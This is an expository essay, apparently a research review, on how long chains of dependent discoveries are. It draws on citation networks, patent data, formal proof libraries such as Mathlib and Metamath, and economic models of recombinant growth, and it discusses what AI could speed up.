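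These figures tend to underestimate latency, the time one step takes however many people work on it, because the method selects for short steps. Suppose two lines of research each last 30 years. One produces a paper every year, and the other consists of six experiments that take five years each. The longest path follows the first line because it has more links, so the analyst reports one year per step, although the second line would have delayed the vaccine just as much.

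Ho and colleagues give every link the same weight because each document has passed some test of originality, such as peer review or a patent examination. They advise against weighting links by time because a slower step is not necessarily more original. Equal weights are reasonable for measuring novelty, but they give a large clinical trial the same weight as a short laboratory paper.

Dates are also a problem because inventors and patent examiners can add citations for years after the first application. A patent may therefore cite a paper newer than the patent's official date, so some steps among patents have negative lengths, down to about −300 days.

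The same networks can show which funders supported work on or near the longest chain. For the shingles vaccine Shingrix, the US defence research agency DARPA funded 38 documents, of which five (13%) were on or near it. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases funded 2,803, of which 67 (2.4%) were. Ho and colleagues describe funders with a high percentage as removing bottlenecks. But DARPA's higher percentage rests on only five documents and could easily be luck. "Near" is also defined loosely, to include chains up to 35% shorter than the longest.

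### From patents to science and between fields

Vaccines are unusual because regulators require so much documentation. For technology in general, the largest studies use patents.

In *The Dual Frontier* (2017), Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones traced citation links between 4.8 million US patents and 32 million research articles. They gave a patent a distance of one if it cited an article directly, two if it cited no article but cited a patent that did, and so on. They found that 61% of patents led back to at least one article, and that 80% of articles cited at least once led forward to a patent. The typical distance was two to four steps.

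Most patented inventions thus have some recorded connection with science, usually a close one. But Ahmadpoor and Jones measured the shortest connection, so two to four steps is the minimum distance in the record. A patent at distance two may also have a chain of 30 earlier patents behind it.

Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016), in *Innovation Network*, tested whether citations can predict later inventions. They used 1.8 million US patents to measure how much each field of technology cited every other field between 1975 and 1994. They then combined this pattern with the growth of patenting in the cited fields to predict each field's patenting after 1995. Fields produced more patents when the fields they had cited had recently produced more.

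The study offers better evidence of dependence than a long chain does, because its predictions could have failed, but it does not measure depth. Some of the effect may come from shared causes. For example, rising demand for electronics could increase patenting in semiconductors and in the devices that use them at about the same time. The result also concerns whole fields, so it cannot show whether any particular invention was necessary.

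### Long chains without dependence

Long chains can appear even in a network where no paper uses anything from another. Evans and colleagues studied such a network, grown by a rule that Derek de Solla Price devised to imitate citation patterns. Papers arrive one at a time, and each cites *m* earlier ones. Each citation goes, with probability *p*, to a paper chosen in proportion to the citations it already has, and otherwise to one chosen at random.

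To get a lower limit on the longest chain, Evans and colleagues started from a paper, moved to the newest paper it cited, and repeated this until they reached the beginning. For paper number *t*, the average length of this chain is:

length ≈ *m*(1 − *p*) ln *t* + a constant

Their simulations, with up to 100 million papers, confirmed the formula. The true longest path was longer, but it also grew with the logarithm of the number of papers.

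Suppose each paper cites ten others, half chosen by popularity and half at random. The millionth paper then has, on average, a chain of more than 60 links behind it, and every tenfold increase in the number of papers adds 11 or 12 more. A chain of 60 links in a real field of that size would therefore be very weak evidence that the discoveries depended on one another.

The model also leaves out scientists' preference for citing recent papers. This preference should lengthen the chains further, because more links fit into the same period when each one spans less time. A fairer test would compare a real network with a shuffled version, in which each paper keeps its date and its number of citations but cites different papers of similar ages. If the real and shuffled chains were equally long, the length of the real ones would reflect citation habits alone.

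Some citations are little better than random. Authors cite colleagues out of courtesy, or copy references from other papers without reading them. Evans and colleagues refer to evidence that authors may not have directly used about 70% of the works in a typical bibliography. Even genuine citations may not form a chain of influence. Shi and colleagues point out that paper A may cite B for a reason unrelated to why B cited C.

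The longest path is especially sensitive to irrelevant citations, because a single one can join two unrelated chains into a longer one. If 90% of citations represented real dependence and errors were independent, only about 12% of 20-link chains would contain no false link. The real figure could be higher or lower, since nobody knows whether the longest chains have a larger share of false links than other chains do.

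Missing citations have the opposite effect. Few physicists cite Newton when they use calculus, and few biologists cite the inventors of the microscope, so the knowledge a field depends on most can disappear from its citations. Citation databases also miss some references, particularly in older work. Because there are errors in both directions, the longest path in a citation network is not a reliable upper limit on necessary depth. Libraries of formal mathematics are more reliable in this respect, because a computer checks each proof against the results it uses.

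### Steps that someone can check

*RSI-Atlas* (RSI AI4AI Research Team, November 2026), a map of 7,317 machine-learning papers, tries to replace citations with research steps that a computer can test. It groups 4,959 of the papers into 630 clusters, each addressing the same task on overlapping data, and follows the citations within each cluster. The longest chain had 19 layers, where a layer is one paper or several that cite one another.

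This chain is more informative than one from a general citation network because all the papers in a cluster are about the same problem. But its links are still citations, which the team warns may only give background. Each chain also stays within one cluster, so it omits any dependence on other areas of machine learning, on mathematics or on better computer chips.

The team therefore defines a "verified research step" as an improvement over a particular earlier method, made under rules fixed in advance and confirmed by an evaluator that runs the code. In a pilot, the team took 20 tasks from six chains of published papers. An AI agent received the earlier method and tried to improve on it without seeing the published improvement. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra succeeded in 12 tasks. Anthropic's Opus 5 succeeded in 10, and in two more after the team repaired its code.

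Some of these improvements used the same idea as the published paper, but most did not. If an agent can reach a similar result by another route, the published method was only one of several alternatives (an OR), and later work may not have needed it. However, the agents' training data may have included the published papers, which would have given them some knowledge of what came later.

The pilot also produced a more direct reason to doubt that some recorded steps were needed. In two tasks on density estimation, which means learning how likely different data are, the team reran the starting models under the pilot's rules and found that they already performed better than the last paper in their chain had reported. At least by that measure, researchers could have reached the end of the chain without any of the published steps in between.

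## Measuring chains in formal mathematics

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematics in a formal language that a computer can check. Lean is one of the most widely used, and its users have built a large shared library, Mathlib. When someone adds a theorem, Lean expands the proof into full detail, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The expanded proof contains the name of each earlier result it uses, so software can collect these names into a dependency graph.

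Such a graph avoids the main faults of citation data, because it includes even the oldest and most familiar results and has no courtesy references. The longest chain behind a theorem is therefore a reliable upper limit on its necessary depth, if one counts steps consistently.

### Tracing 2 + 2 = 4 back to the axioms

Metamath, a simpler proof system than Lean, has a library that starts from the axioms of logic and set theory. According to its website, the longest path from the theorem 2 + 2 = 4 back to an axiom is 184 layers deep, and the complete proof uses 2,913 smaller theorems, which have 26,323 steps in total.

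The proof is so long because 2 and 4 are complex numbers in this library, and the complex numbers had to be constructed first. The path starts with the facts that 2 is a complex number and that it is a real number, then goes through the construction of the real numbers, fractions, whole numbers, functions and ordered pairs, down to an axiom of elementary logic. The same construction takes about 200 pages in textbooks.

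If each of the 2,913 theorems took equally long to prove, the work would be about 16 times the span. Unlimited provers could therefore prove 2 + 2 = 4 at most about 16 times as fast as one prover.

These figures depend on where the chain starts. In *Trying to understand 2p2e4*, forum user Anarcocap-socdem (2024) asked why Metamath's own software gave a longest path of only 84 layers, with 619 smaller theorems. Mario Carneiro, who works on Metamath, replied that the library now takes the basic laws of real numbers as axioms, so the software no longer follows the chain through the construction of the real numbers, although the proof still uses some set theory. This change is the main reason the depth fell by 100 layers. The depth also depends on the route. According to Metamath Proof Explorer's *Theorem 2p2e4*, a similar proof for a simpler kind of number needs fewer intermediate steps.

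### The depth of Mathlib

In February 2026, Mathlib contained 308,129 declarations, which are named items such as definitions and theorems. One can draw its dependency graph at the level of declarations, of the files that contain them, or of groups of declarations with related names, such as those about prime numbers. The depth is different at each level:

| Level | Items | Direct links | Links in the longest chain | Items ÷ items on the longest chain |
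|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 7,563 | 23,570 | 153 | 49 |
| Declarations | 308,129 | 8,436,366 | 83 | 3,668 |
| Name groups | 10,097 | 332,081 | 7, after merging loops | – |

A chain of 83 links contains 84 declarations, so some descriptions of Mathlib give its depth as 84. For the same reason, they give the depth of the name groups as 8 instead of 7.

In Mathlib, the chain of files is nearly twice as long as the chain of declarations, because files can be linked through unrelated declarations. Suppose file C uses one theorem from file B, and a different theorem in B uses something from file A. The files form a chain of two links, although no theorem in C depends on anything in A. This happens often, because a file typically uses only 1.6% of the declarations in a file it imports. Chains of papers probably exaggerate depth for the same reason, since scientific papers also contain many separate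 results.

Larger groups can depend on each other, which creates a different problem. For example, some results about whole numbers use results about negative numbers, and vice versa. In Mathlib, 58% of the name groups belong to a single tangle in which every group depends, directly or indirectly, on every other. The depth of seven comes from treating each tangle as one item, so it is a poor measure of the order of the mathematics inside. A similar problem would arise in deciding whether physics depends on chemistry.

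The last column of the table gives the ratio of work to span if every item takes the same time. For declarations the ratio is 3,668, far above the 16 for 2 + 2 = 4, because the library contains thousands of theorems that do not depend on one another. In Mathlib, 44.8% of theorems are not used by anything else in the library. The ratio also includes some results that nobody had to think of, because Lean automatically turns many theorems about multiplication into matching ones about addition.

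### Compiling Mathlib in parallel

The time Lean takes to compile Mathlib, which includes checking its proofs, can be used to test the theory of work and span. A published estimate of the greatest possible speedup from compiling files in parallel is 22.4. The estimate is explained as 7,563 files divided by a critical path of 161 files, but this gives 47. The figure makes more sense as the total compile time divided by the compile time of the critical path, which is by definition the chain that takes longest to compile. If so, files on the critical path take about twice as long to compile as the average file.

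The 161 files also seem to conflict with the 153 links in the table, since a chain of 153 links contains only 154 files. The longer path probably comes from a different version of the graph, which has 47,201 links instead of 23,570.

Measured times show a limit of roughly this size. Limperg (2025), in *Better Mathlib build scaling on v4.19.0-rc2*, compiled Mathlib on machines with different numbers of processor cores. Compilation took just over 30 minutes on 16 cores, under 13 minutes on 64 and under 12 on 96, but it took longer on 192 cores than on 96. Ullrich (2026), in *A deep dive into Lean's processing pipeline*, reported that it took nine and a half minutes, with about 23 cores busy on average.

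Limperg also compared two versions of Lean. The newer one can work on several theorems within a file at once, which in effect splits one long step into shorter ones. This made no difference on 16 cores, because there was already enough work to keep them busy. On 64 cores, where the critical path limited the speed, it cut the time from 16 minutes to under 13.

### Along the longest path

The longest chain of files starts at the file containing Dirichlet's theorem on primes. Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet proved in 1837 that a sequence with a constant step, such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on, contains infinitely many primes if its first term and step have no common factor. The chain runs through special functions, measure theory (a general theory of length and area), topology, ordered sets and logic, then through the code for Lean's proof-writing tools. It ends at a utility that checks how Mathlib's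 folders depend on one another.

The last few links are software housekeeping, which a mathematician working on paper could ignore. The middle links are real mathematics, but Dirichlet managed without many of them, including modern measure theory, which Henri Lebesgue developed more than sixty years after Dirichlet's proof. Mathlib's contributors built on measure theory because it was already in the library and also covers many other cases.

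### Links that another proof would not have

Lean automatically adds 74.2% of the links between declarations. When somebody writes *a* + 0 = *a*, Lean works out which kind of addition and which zero they mean, and records a link for each choice. For example, the proof that no whole number is less than itself has three links, one to the earlier theorem it uses and two that concern the meaning of the "less than" sign. Another proof assistant could produce a different graph from the same mathematics.

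A different proof would also change the graph. For 43.9% of links, the later result uses the earlier one only in its proof. A new proof might avoid any of these links, as Zermelo's proof about prime factors avoided Euclid's lemma. The remaining links involve something in the later result's statement, such as the definition of a prime. They would remain after a new proof unless mathematicians also changed the statement or the definitions.

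The shares depend partly on the software that extracts the links. *The Network Structure of Mathlib 4*, an online technical report, used a different tool on a later version of Mathlib and nine related projects. It found a similar share of links that came only from proofs (41%), but 33% came only from statements, compared with 8.1% in the February data. The tool also records more kinds of link. When these are included, 2,980 declarations in basic algebra form a loop, so a longest chain through them has no clear meaning.

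Even when a proof needs an earlier result, mathematicians do not always have to wait for it. They can use a statement before anybody has proved it, as number theorists have done in many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis. Teams that formalise a long proof often agree on the statements of the lemmas first and then prove them in any order. Working ahead in this way wastes little effort, because a lemma has only two possible outcomes and the team usually has good reason to expect that it is true.

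### How definitions shorten proofs

A chain of lemmas also saves an enormous amount of writing. Carneiro gives a simple case in which theorem 2 uses theorem 1 twice, theorem 3 uses theorem 2 twice, and so on. If mathematicians had to write out each earlier proof every time they used it, the length would double at every level. Without this reuse, Metamath's proof of 2 + 2 = 4 would grow from 26,323 steps to about 7.4 × 10^28.

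In *Compression Is All You Need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) measured the same effect in Mathlib. They replaced every name with its full definition or proof until only basic symbols remained. The longest expansion reached about 10^104 symbols. On average, the expanded length roughly doubled with each level of depth, while the text people had written for each item stayed about the same length, even at the end of a long chain.

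Aksenov and colleagues compare this with decimal notation, which needs seven digits to write a million instead of a million strokes. In their mathematical model, a few well-chosen abbreviations can shorten expressions exponentially if the order of the symbols does not matter. If order matters, even a much larger stock of abbreviations may shorten the hardest expressions only by a constant factor. Mathlib's data fit the first case. They conclude that the mathematics people value is a small and unusually compressible part of everything people could prove. This conclusion rests on an analogy, since they have not identified which definitions in Mathlib correspond to the model's abbreviations.

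Their measurements also matter for necessary depth, which means little in mathematics without a limit on the size of a step. In principle, a mathematician could eliminate every lemma by copying its proof wherever it is needed. The theorem would then follow from the axioms in a single step, but the proof might have 10^104 symbols. A mathematician, human or artificial, who could handle longer steps would need fewer of them.

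The compression data also cast some doubt on the figure of 83 links. Doubling a length 83 times multiplies it by only about 10^25, and reaching 10^104 would take around 345 levels of doubling. Either the chains that Aksenov and colleagues measured were several times longer, perhaps because they counted links differently, or the longest result grew much faster than average. But even if the longest chain had 345 declarations, Mathlib would have almost 900 times as many, so it would still be very wide compared with its depth.

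### A large library written by AI

Most of Mathlib's contributors chose which results to add and how to arrange them. In *FORMATHEORIA*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead had AI agents reconstruct a body of mathematics from scattered books and papers. Their target was the classification of finite simple groups. This classification lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Around a hundred mathematicians produced the original proof over several decades.

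In about seven months, the system wrote more than 994,000 lines of Lean covering major parts of the classification. One of the main results, the Bender–Suzuki theorem, depends directly or indirectly on 30,298 declarations. The development also includes the odd order theorem, which an earlier team took six years to formalise in another proof assistant.

The agents could not plan the whole job in advance, even though people had already done the mathematics. The sources often left their dependencies unstated, and a failed proof attempt could reveal a missing result. The agents then had to find and formalise that result, which might depend on others.

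Where the agents knew the dependencies, they could work on separate proofs at the same time. In a controlled test, this cut the time for a set of proofs by 76.1%, a 4.2-fold speedup. The test covered only selected targets, so it does not show the limit on speedup for the whole development.

### The order of proof and the order of discovery

A proof library derives everything from axioms, often reversing the order in which the mathematics was discovered. According to Metamath's website, people used numbers for centuries before set theory existed, and mathematicians later worked backwards from numbers to axioms. Treating the 184 layers behind 2 + 2 = 4 as a sequence of discoveries would therefore wrongly imply that people learned to add no earlier than the late nineteenth century.

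The same mistake is possible in other sciences. A modern textbook derives the behaviour of gases from the motion of molecules, but scientists had measured that behaviour long before they agreed that molecules existed. A textbook's chain of explanations may therefore be much longer than the chain of discoveries that scientists needed.

Proof libraries also leave out latency. Every link counts as one, whether the proof took an afternoon or a decade to find. In the classification of finite simple groups, for example, the "quasithin" case remained unproved for more than two decades after mathematicians announced that the classification was complete. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith eventually proved it in two volumes. A dependency graph could show which results their proof used, but not how long the classification had remained incomplete without it. The seven months that Nie and colleagues'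 system took don't measure such delays either, because the agents started from proofs that people had already found.

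## Growth by combining existing ideas

Citation networks and proof libraries contain only past discoveries. To study how fast new ones could arrive, economists have modeled where ideas come from. In the best-known models, researchers produce new ideas by combining old ones, a process economists call recombinant growth. Gutenberg's printing press, for example, combined movable type, paper, ink, advances in metalworking and a wine press.

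### Weitzman's cross-bred ideas

Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compared research to an agricultural station that breeds better plants by crossing existing varieties. In the simplest version of his model, every pair of existing ideas is a candidate for a new one. If there are *A* ideas, the number of pairs is:

*C*(*A*) = *A*(*A* − 1)/2

Researchers have already looked at the old pairs, so the number of new candidates in period *t* is:

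*H*(*t*) = *C*(*A*(*t*)) − *C*(*A*(*t* − 1))

Most candidate ideas fail. In *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, Tsur and Zemel (2006) give the number of useful new ideas as *H* × *π*(*R*/*H*), where *H* is the number of candidates, *R* is total research spending, and *π* is the probability that a candidate succeeds, which rises with spending per candidate.

The online article *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* works through an example that starts with 100 ideas. Researchers test every new pair, and 1% of the pairs are useful. The table below continues the calculation. Its last column adds a limit of 50 new pairs tested per period for each existing idea. The limit rises with the number of ideas because a society with more ideas is richer and can pay for more tests.

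| Start of period | Ideas if researchers test every new pair | New pairs | Ideas if testing is limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 100 |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 149 |
| 3 | 210 | 10,919 | 210 |
| 4 | 319 | 28,776 | 315 |
| 5 | 607 | 133,200 | 473 |
| 6 | 1,939 | 1,694,970 | 709 |
| 7 | 18,889 | 176,508,825 | 1,063 |
| 8 | 1,783,977 | about 1.6 trillion | 1,595 |

Without the limit, the number of ideas soon grows faster than any exponential, because the number in each period is roughly proportional to the square of the number in the previous period. With the limit, growth eventually becomes exponential, at 50% per period.

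The equation gives the same result. When there are far more candidates than researchers can afford to study, spending per candidate is tiny, and *π*(*R*/*H*) is close to *π*′(0) × *R*/*H*, where *π*′(0) is the chance of success bought by the first unit of spending. Multiplying by *H* then cancels *H*, leaving:

useful new ideas ≈ *π*′(0) × *R*

Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited by society's capacity to turn potential ideas into usable ones, not by the number of potential ideas. In his model, an AI that only proposed more combinations would therefore not speed up growth, but one that made tests cheaper or more numerous would.

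### The best of many recipes

In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (2022) found it disappointing that combinations contribute so little to Weitzman's growth rate. In his own model, ideas are recipes. Each of *N* ingredients is either in a recipe or not, so there are *K* = 2^*N* possible recipes. The productivity of each recipe is a random draw, and the economy uses the best recipe that researchers have found so far.

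Suppose the draws come from an exponential distribution, in which the probability of exceeding *x* is *e*^(−*x*). This distribution has a thin tail, meaning that extremely good recipes are very rare. After *K* draws, the probability that the next one beats the record is about 1/*K*, just as today has a one in *K* chance of being the hottest of *K* similar days. If *Z* is the productivity of the best recipe so far, then:

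*e*^(−*Z*) ≈ 1/*K*, and therefore *Z* ≈ ln *K* = *N* ln 2

The number of possible recipes grows exponentially with the number of ingredients, but the productivity of the best recipe grows with the logarithm of the number of recipes, so it is proportional to the number of ingredients. Ten ingredients give about a thousand recipes, and the best has a productivity of around 7. Twenty give about a million recipes and a best of around 14, and forty give about a trillion and a best of around 28. If researchers add 2% more ingredients each year, productivity also grows by 2% a year.

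If the number of recipes grew by only 2% a year, *Z* would rise by the same amount every year, and its percentage growth would fall towards zero. This is why an earlier model by the economist Samuel Kortum, which left out combinations, needed a distribution with a much fatter tail.

Steady growth still depends on the shape of the distribution's tail. With a normal distribution, productivity grows half as fast as the number of ingredients. With a lognormal distribution, which has a somewhat fatter tail, growth accelerates without limit. With some thinner-tailed distributions, growth slows toward zero. Nobody has a representative sample of untried recipes that would show which distribution is right.

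Jones also has to explain how researchers evaluate so many recipes, since adding one ingredient to a set of forty creates another trillion. He says that people can dismiss most bad combinations quickly, as chess grandmasters do with bad moves. He also quotes the economist George Akerlof, who asked whether most combinations aren't "like chicken ice cream". This is plausible for recipes that people can reject by thinking about them, but less so for a drug combination whose side effects appear only in a trial. Weitzman's limit on testing would still apply there.

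### Two centuries of patents

American patent examiners label each patent with codes for the technologies that make it new. One code, for example, covers measuring instruments that use high-temperature superconductors. Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014), in *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, used these codes to study patents granted between 1790 and 2010. They found that 77% had at least two codes. The share with only one code fell from nearly half in the nineteenth century to about 12% by the end of the period.

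Until about 1870, the number of codes grew as fast as the number of patents. After that, new codes became rare, but inventors kept finding new combinations steadily, at about 60 for every 100 patents. There are now about 161,000 codes, which could form 13 billion pairs, and many patents combine more than two. Youn and colleagues calculate that the gap between possible and actual combinations has widened.

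These results support Weitzman's view that combinations are not scarce, although many of the untried ones are useless, such as the espresso-making toothbrush that Youn and colleagues mention. But the data probably exaggerate the slowdown in new building blocks. When the Patent Office introduces a code, it also adds the code to any earlier patents that fit. A technology that examiners first recognised in 1980 can therefore appear to date from 1860. The codes also describe only what is new about an invention, so they don't list its prerequisites.

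Researchers disagree about whether new combinations have become more common. Jones cites work by Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas finding that new combinations rose from 50% of US patents in the 1800s to more than 75% in recent decades, whereas Youn and colleagues find a constant 60%.

Jones's evidence concerns the number of new ideas. In Kortum's model, each new idea is a large improvement, so a constant number per year is enough for steady growth. In Jones's model, improvements are small, so the number of new ideas per year has to grow exponentially. US inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fits Kortum's model, but they received 186,000 in 2019. Legal changes may explain some of the increase. A count of "breakthrough" patents, identified from their text, rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century, though it was fairly flat between 1950 and 1980.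 The evidence favours small improvements over large ones, but it is weaker support for the recipe model, since new ideas could be small improvements without being combinations of existing ones.

About 40% of patents reuse an earlier combination, far more than if inventors picked combinations at random. In about half of recent patents with several technology codes, the codes all fall in one broad class of technology. One possible reason is that inventors know only a small part of what they could combine.

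### The burden of knowledge

To combine two ideas, a person has to know both, or know one and work with someone who knows the other. Suppose 100 specialists divide all knowledge equally, with no overlap. Then only about 1% of all pairs of ideas consist of two ideas known to the same specialist.

Benjamin Jones (2005), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, argued that this problem grows as knowledge accumulates. Each generation has more to learn before it can add anything, so its members must study longer or specialise more narrowly, and specialists depend more on teams. To test this, he combined patent records with the ages of 55,000 inventors. Age at first invention, his proxy for length of education, rose over time, as did specialisation and team size. These trends held across a wide range of technologies.

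All three trends fit the theory, but each could also have other causes. Teams might grow because equipment is more expensive or because working with people far away is easier. Jones found in *Age and Great Invention* (2005) that people also produce notable inventions and ideas at a later average age than they did a century ago, and that they are productive for a shorter part of their lives. A scientist who retires at 65 and makes a first discovery at 30 instead of 25 loses an eighth of their productive years.

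AI could avoid much of this burden. Every human scientist has to repeat the education of the previous generation, but an AI company can train a model once and copy it, and each copy starts with everything the model has learned. The same model can also learn all 100 specialists' fields, so it can consider pairs of ideas that no single specialist would see.

This affects chains of discoveries as well as the total number of ideas. When a discovery opens a new field, the next step may have to wait while people learn the field. If that takes five years, the chain takes five years longer, whereas an AI could read the results and start at once. But a model may lack practical skills that nobody has written down, and its copies share its gaps and mistakes. A million copies may therefore search less widely than a million people with different educations.

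### Finding needles in haystacks

*Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2019) combines access to knowledge and skill at searching it in one model of growth. If the world has *A* ideas, a single researcher can use *A*^*φ* of them, where *φ* is between 0 and 1. With *φ* at 0.5, a researcher can use 1,000 ideas out of a million, or 0.1%, and 10,000 out of 100 million, or only 0.01%.

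Those ideas form 2^(*A*^*φ*) combinations. Writing *q* for how well researchers can find the useful ones, the rate of discovery by *L* researchers is proportional to:

*L*^*λ* × (2^(*q* × *A*^*φ*) − 1)/*q*

The exponent *λ* again allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work. As *q* approaches zero, the second part of the formula approaches *A*^*φ* × ln 2, so a researcher who can use twice as many ideas makes only twice as many discoveries. For a researcher who can use 100 ideas, better searching raises this part of the formula from 69 when *q* is zero to 620 when *q* is 0.05 and 10,230 when *q* is 0.1.

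AI tools that find relevant papers raise *φ*. The long-run growth rate of ideas is *λn*/(1 − *φ*), where *n* is the population growth rate, so raising *φ* from 0.5 to 0.75 would double it. AI tools that predict which combinations will work, such as software for choosing drug molecules, raise *q* instead. Agrawal and colleagues assume that *q* eventually returns to zero, because the growing number of combinations overwhelms any tool. Under that assumption, such tools would bring a burst of discoveries before growth returned to its old rate.

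If *q* instead stayed even slightly above zero, growth would eventually accelerate without limit. Agrawal and colleagues rule this out partly because the model would stop working, and they have no measurements of *q*. Their model therefore shows that better prediction could matter enormously, but not how long the effect would last.

A later model by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, focuses on testing. An AI ranks the candidates, and researchers test them one at a time, starting with the most promising. If one of 1,000 candidates works, researchers who test them in random order need about 500 tests on average. If the AI puts the right candidate in its top ten, they need at most ten. This would shorten testing by avoiding many failed trials, but each remaining trial would take as long as before.

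In a 2026 talk, *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, Oettl divided research into choosing a question, finding an idea, designing a solution and testing it. He thinks AI currently helps most with design. In drug development, the bottleneck then moves to clinical trials, which take more than ten years. Software developers, however, can test their designs on a computer, so they can repeat the whole cycle quickly.

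Oettl's equation does not quite match this account. It multiplies the productivities of the four stages, so making design ten times as productive makes research as a whole ten times as productive, however slow the trials are. But when stages happen one after another, their times add up, so slow trials would limit the speedup, as in Amdahl's law.

### Counting ideas without ordering them

Most of these models count the available combinations without tracking the order in which researchers have to make them. In the table of Weitzman's process, unlimited testing has produced about 1,100 times as many ideas as limited testing by the start of period 8. But every idea from period 7 is seven steps from the original 100 in both cases, because each new pair includes an idea from the period before. An invention that needs seven rounds of combination would therefore take seven periods even with unlimited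 testing.

Charles Jones notes that nobody could have invented the smartphone before the telephone, radio and semiconductors, and argues that his model allows for this order because new ideas can become ingredients. But his equations track only the number of ingredients, and a recipe can use any number of them at once. Like his equation for research effort, the model therefore includes the total work but not the span, which is the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another.

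*Recombinant Search* (Bardhi and Callander, 2026) is an exception. In its model, researchers work in sequence and use the ideas others have already explored to predict how new ones will turn out. Their best strategy is to pair something familiar in one field with something new in another, and never to try something new in two fields at once. A combination that is new in five fields would therefore take at least five successive advances. Having more possible combinations would not remove this delay, because researchers are uncertain how each combination will turn out and need the result of one to judge the next.

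## Models in which each invention makes others possible

The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for everything that people or nature can make in one step from what exists now. The idea comes from his work on molecules and evolution, and it has an exact definition in chemistry. Kauffman explains in Edge's *What Do You Believe Is True Even Though You Cannot Prove It?* (2005) that the adjacent possible of a set of compounds is the set of new compounds that a single reaction among them can produce. Each new compound can then take part in further reactions, which makes more compounds possible.

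In a dependency graph, the adjacent possible is the set of discoveries that have not been made yet but whose prerequisites all have. If engineers have only silk weaving and the Geissler tube, the adjacent possible contains the punch card, neon lighting and the diode. Once somebody makes the punch card, the Jacquard loom enters the adjacent possible too.

Outside chemistry, nobody can list all the possibilities that existing things open up. Kauffman (2003), in *The Adjacent Possible*, gives the example of a squirrel whose loose flaps of skin turn out to work as wings when it jumps from a tree. A biologist could have described the flaps completely without thinking of flight, and Kauffman argues that inventions are just as hard to foresee. Mathematical models avoid this problem by counting possibilities without describing them.

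### An urn that gains new colours

Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2013), in *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, represent the adjacent possible by an urn of coloured balls. Each colour stands for an idea, a word or a song. The urn starts with *N*₀ balls, all of different colours, and the model repeats three steps:

1. Draw a ball at random and record its colour.
2. Put the ball back with *ρ* extra balls of the same colour.
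3. If the colour has never come up before, also add *ν* + 1 balls, each of a brand-new colour.

Step 2 is reinforcement, which makes familiar things more likely to recur. Step 3 is triggering, in which one novelty makes others possible.

Let *D* be the number of different colours drawn after *t* draws. Each novelty uses up one undrawn colour and adds *ν* + 1, so the urn contains *N*₀ + *νD* undrawn colours. It contains *N*₀ + (*ν* + 1)*D* + *ρt* balls in total. The chance that the next draw is a novelty is therefore:

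d*D*/d*t* = (*N*₀ + *νD*) / (*N*₀ + (*ν* + 1)*D* + *ρt*)

If reinforcement is stronger than triggering (*ρ* > *ν*), copies of old colours eventually fill most of the urn. The right-hand side then approaches *νD*/(*ρt*), which gives:

*D* ∝ *t*^(*ν*/*ρ*)

With *ν* = 1 and *ρ* = 2, a hundred times as many draws produce only ten times as many novelties. If triggering is stronger (*ν* > *ρ*), the share of draws that are novelties approaches (*ν* − *ρ*)/(*ν* + 1), which is one half when *ν* = 3 and *ρ* = 1.

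Tria and colleagues compared the formula with four large records of human activity. The exponent describes how fast the number of different items grows as the record gets longer:

| Record | Items | Exponent | Growth in different items when the record is ten times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 4,600 English books | Words | 0.45 | 2.8 times |
| Last.fm, a music site | Artists | 0.56 | 3.6 times |
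| Last.fm | Songs | 0.68 | 4.8 times |
| Wikipedia | Pages edited | 0.77 | 5.9 times |
| del.icio.us, a bookmarking site | Tags | 0.78 | 6.0 times |

The urn can match any exponent between 0 and 1 with a suitable choice of *ν*/*ρ*, so these matches are a weak test of the model. The order of events is more informative. Tria and colleagues found that songs by the same artist came closer together in the Last.fm record than in a shuffled version of it, and Wikipedia edits showed a similar pattern. To reproduce this clustering, they had to extend the urn so that each draw favours colours related to the previous one.

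The clustering is good evidence that one novelty leads people to another, but weak evidence that the later one required the earlier one. Most of these novelties were new only to the person who came across them. Someone who discovers a band may play five of its songs in a row, but could have heard the fifth song without the other four.

The growth curve alone cannot show that triggering happened. Tria, Loreto and Servedio (2018) show in *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's laws* that a small change to the reinforcement rule turns the urn into the Poisson–Dirichlet process, a standard statistical model in which the order of items in a sequence does not affect its probability. By Bruno de Finetti's theorem, the same sequences could come from independent draws from an endless list, with each item's frequency set at random beforehand and no item making any other possible.

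The curve does rule out some models. If all the colours are in the urn from the start in equal numbers, novelties eventually run out. In an earlier urn model by Fred Hoppe, novelties appear but do not trigger others, and their number grows only logarithmically with the number of draws, which is too slow to fit the curve.

Variation between records narrows the choice of models further. In real texts, the spread in the number of different words grows in proportion to the average, whereas drawing words at random from a single fixed list would make it grow with the square root of the average. The urn model reproduces the proportional growth when reinforcement is stronger than triggering, but the Poisson–Dirichlet process also reproduces it. A simpler explanation is that books on different topics use different words.

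### The TAP equation

The TAP equation, named after the "theory of the adjacent possible", counts the combinations that people could make from existing things. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, used it to explain the Industrial Revolution. If *M*(*t*) is the number of different goods at time *t*, then:

*M*(*t* + 1) = *M*(*t*) + the sum, over *i* from 1 to *M*(*t*), of *α*ᵢ × *C*(*M*(*t*), *i*)

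Here *C*(*M*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* goods from *M*, and *α*ᵢ is the fraction of those choices that produce a useful new good in one time step. The fraction usually falls as *i* rises, because many things are harder to combine than a few. Weitzman's model used only pairs.

In *The TAP equation*, Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022) run a version in which the sum starts at *i* = 2 and every combination succeeds. Two goods have one combination, bringing the total to three. Three goods have three pairs and one triple, bringing the total to seven. Seven goods have 120 combinations, bringing the total to 127. The next step brings the total to more than 10^38.

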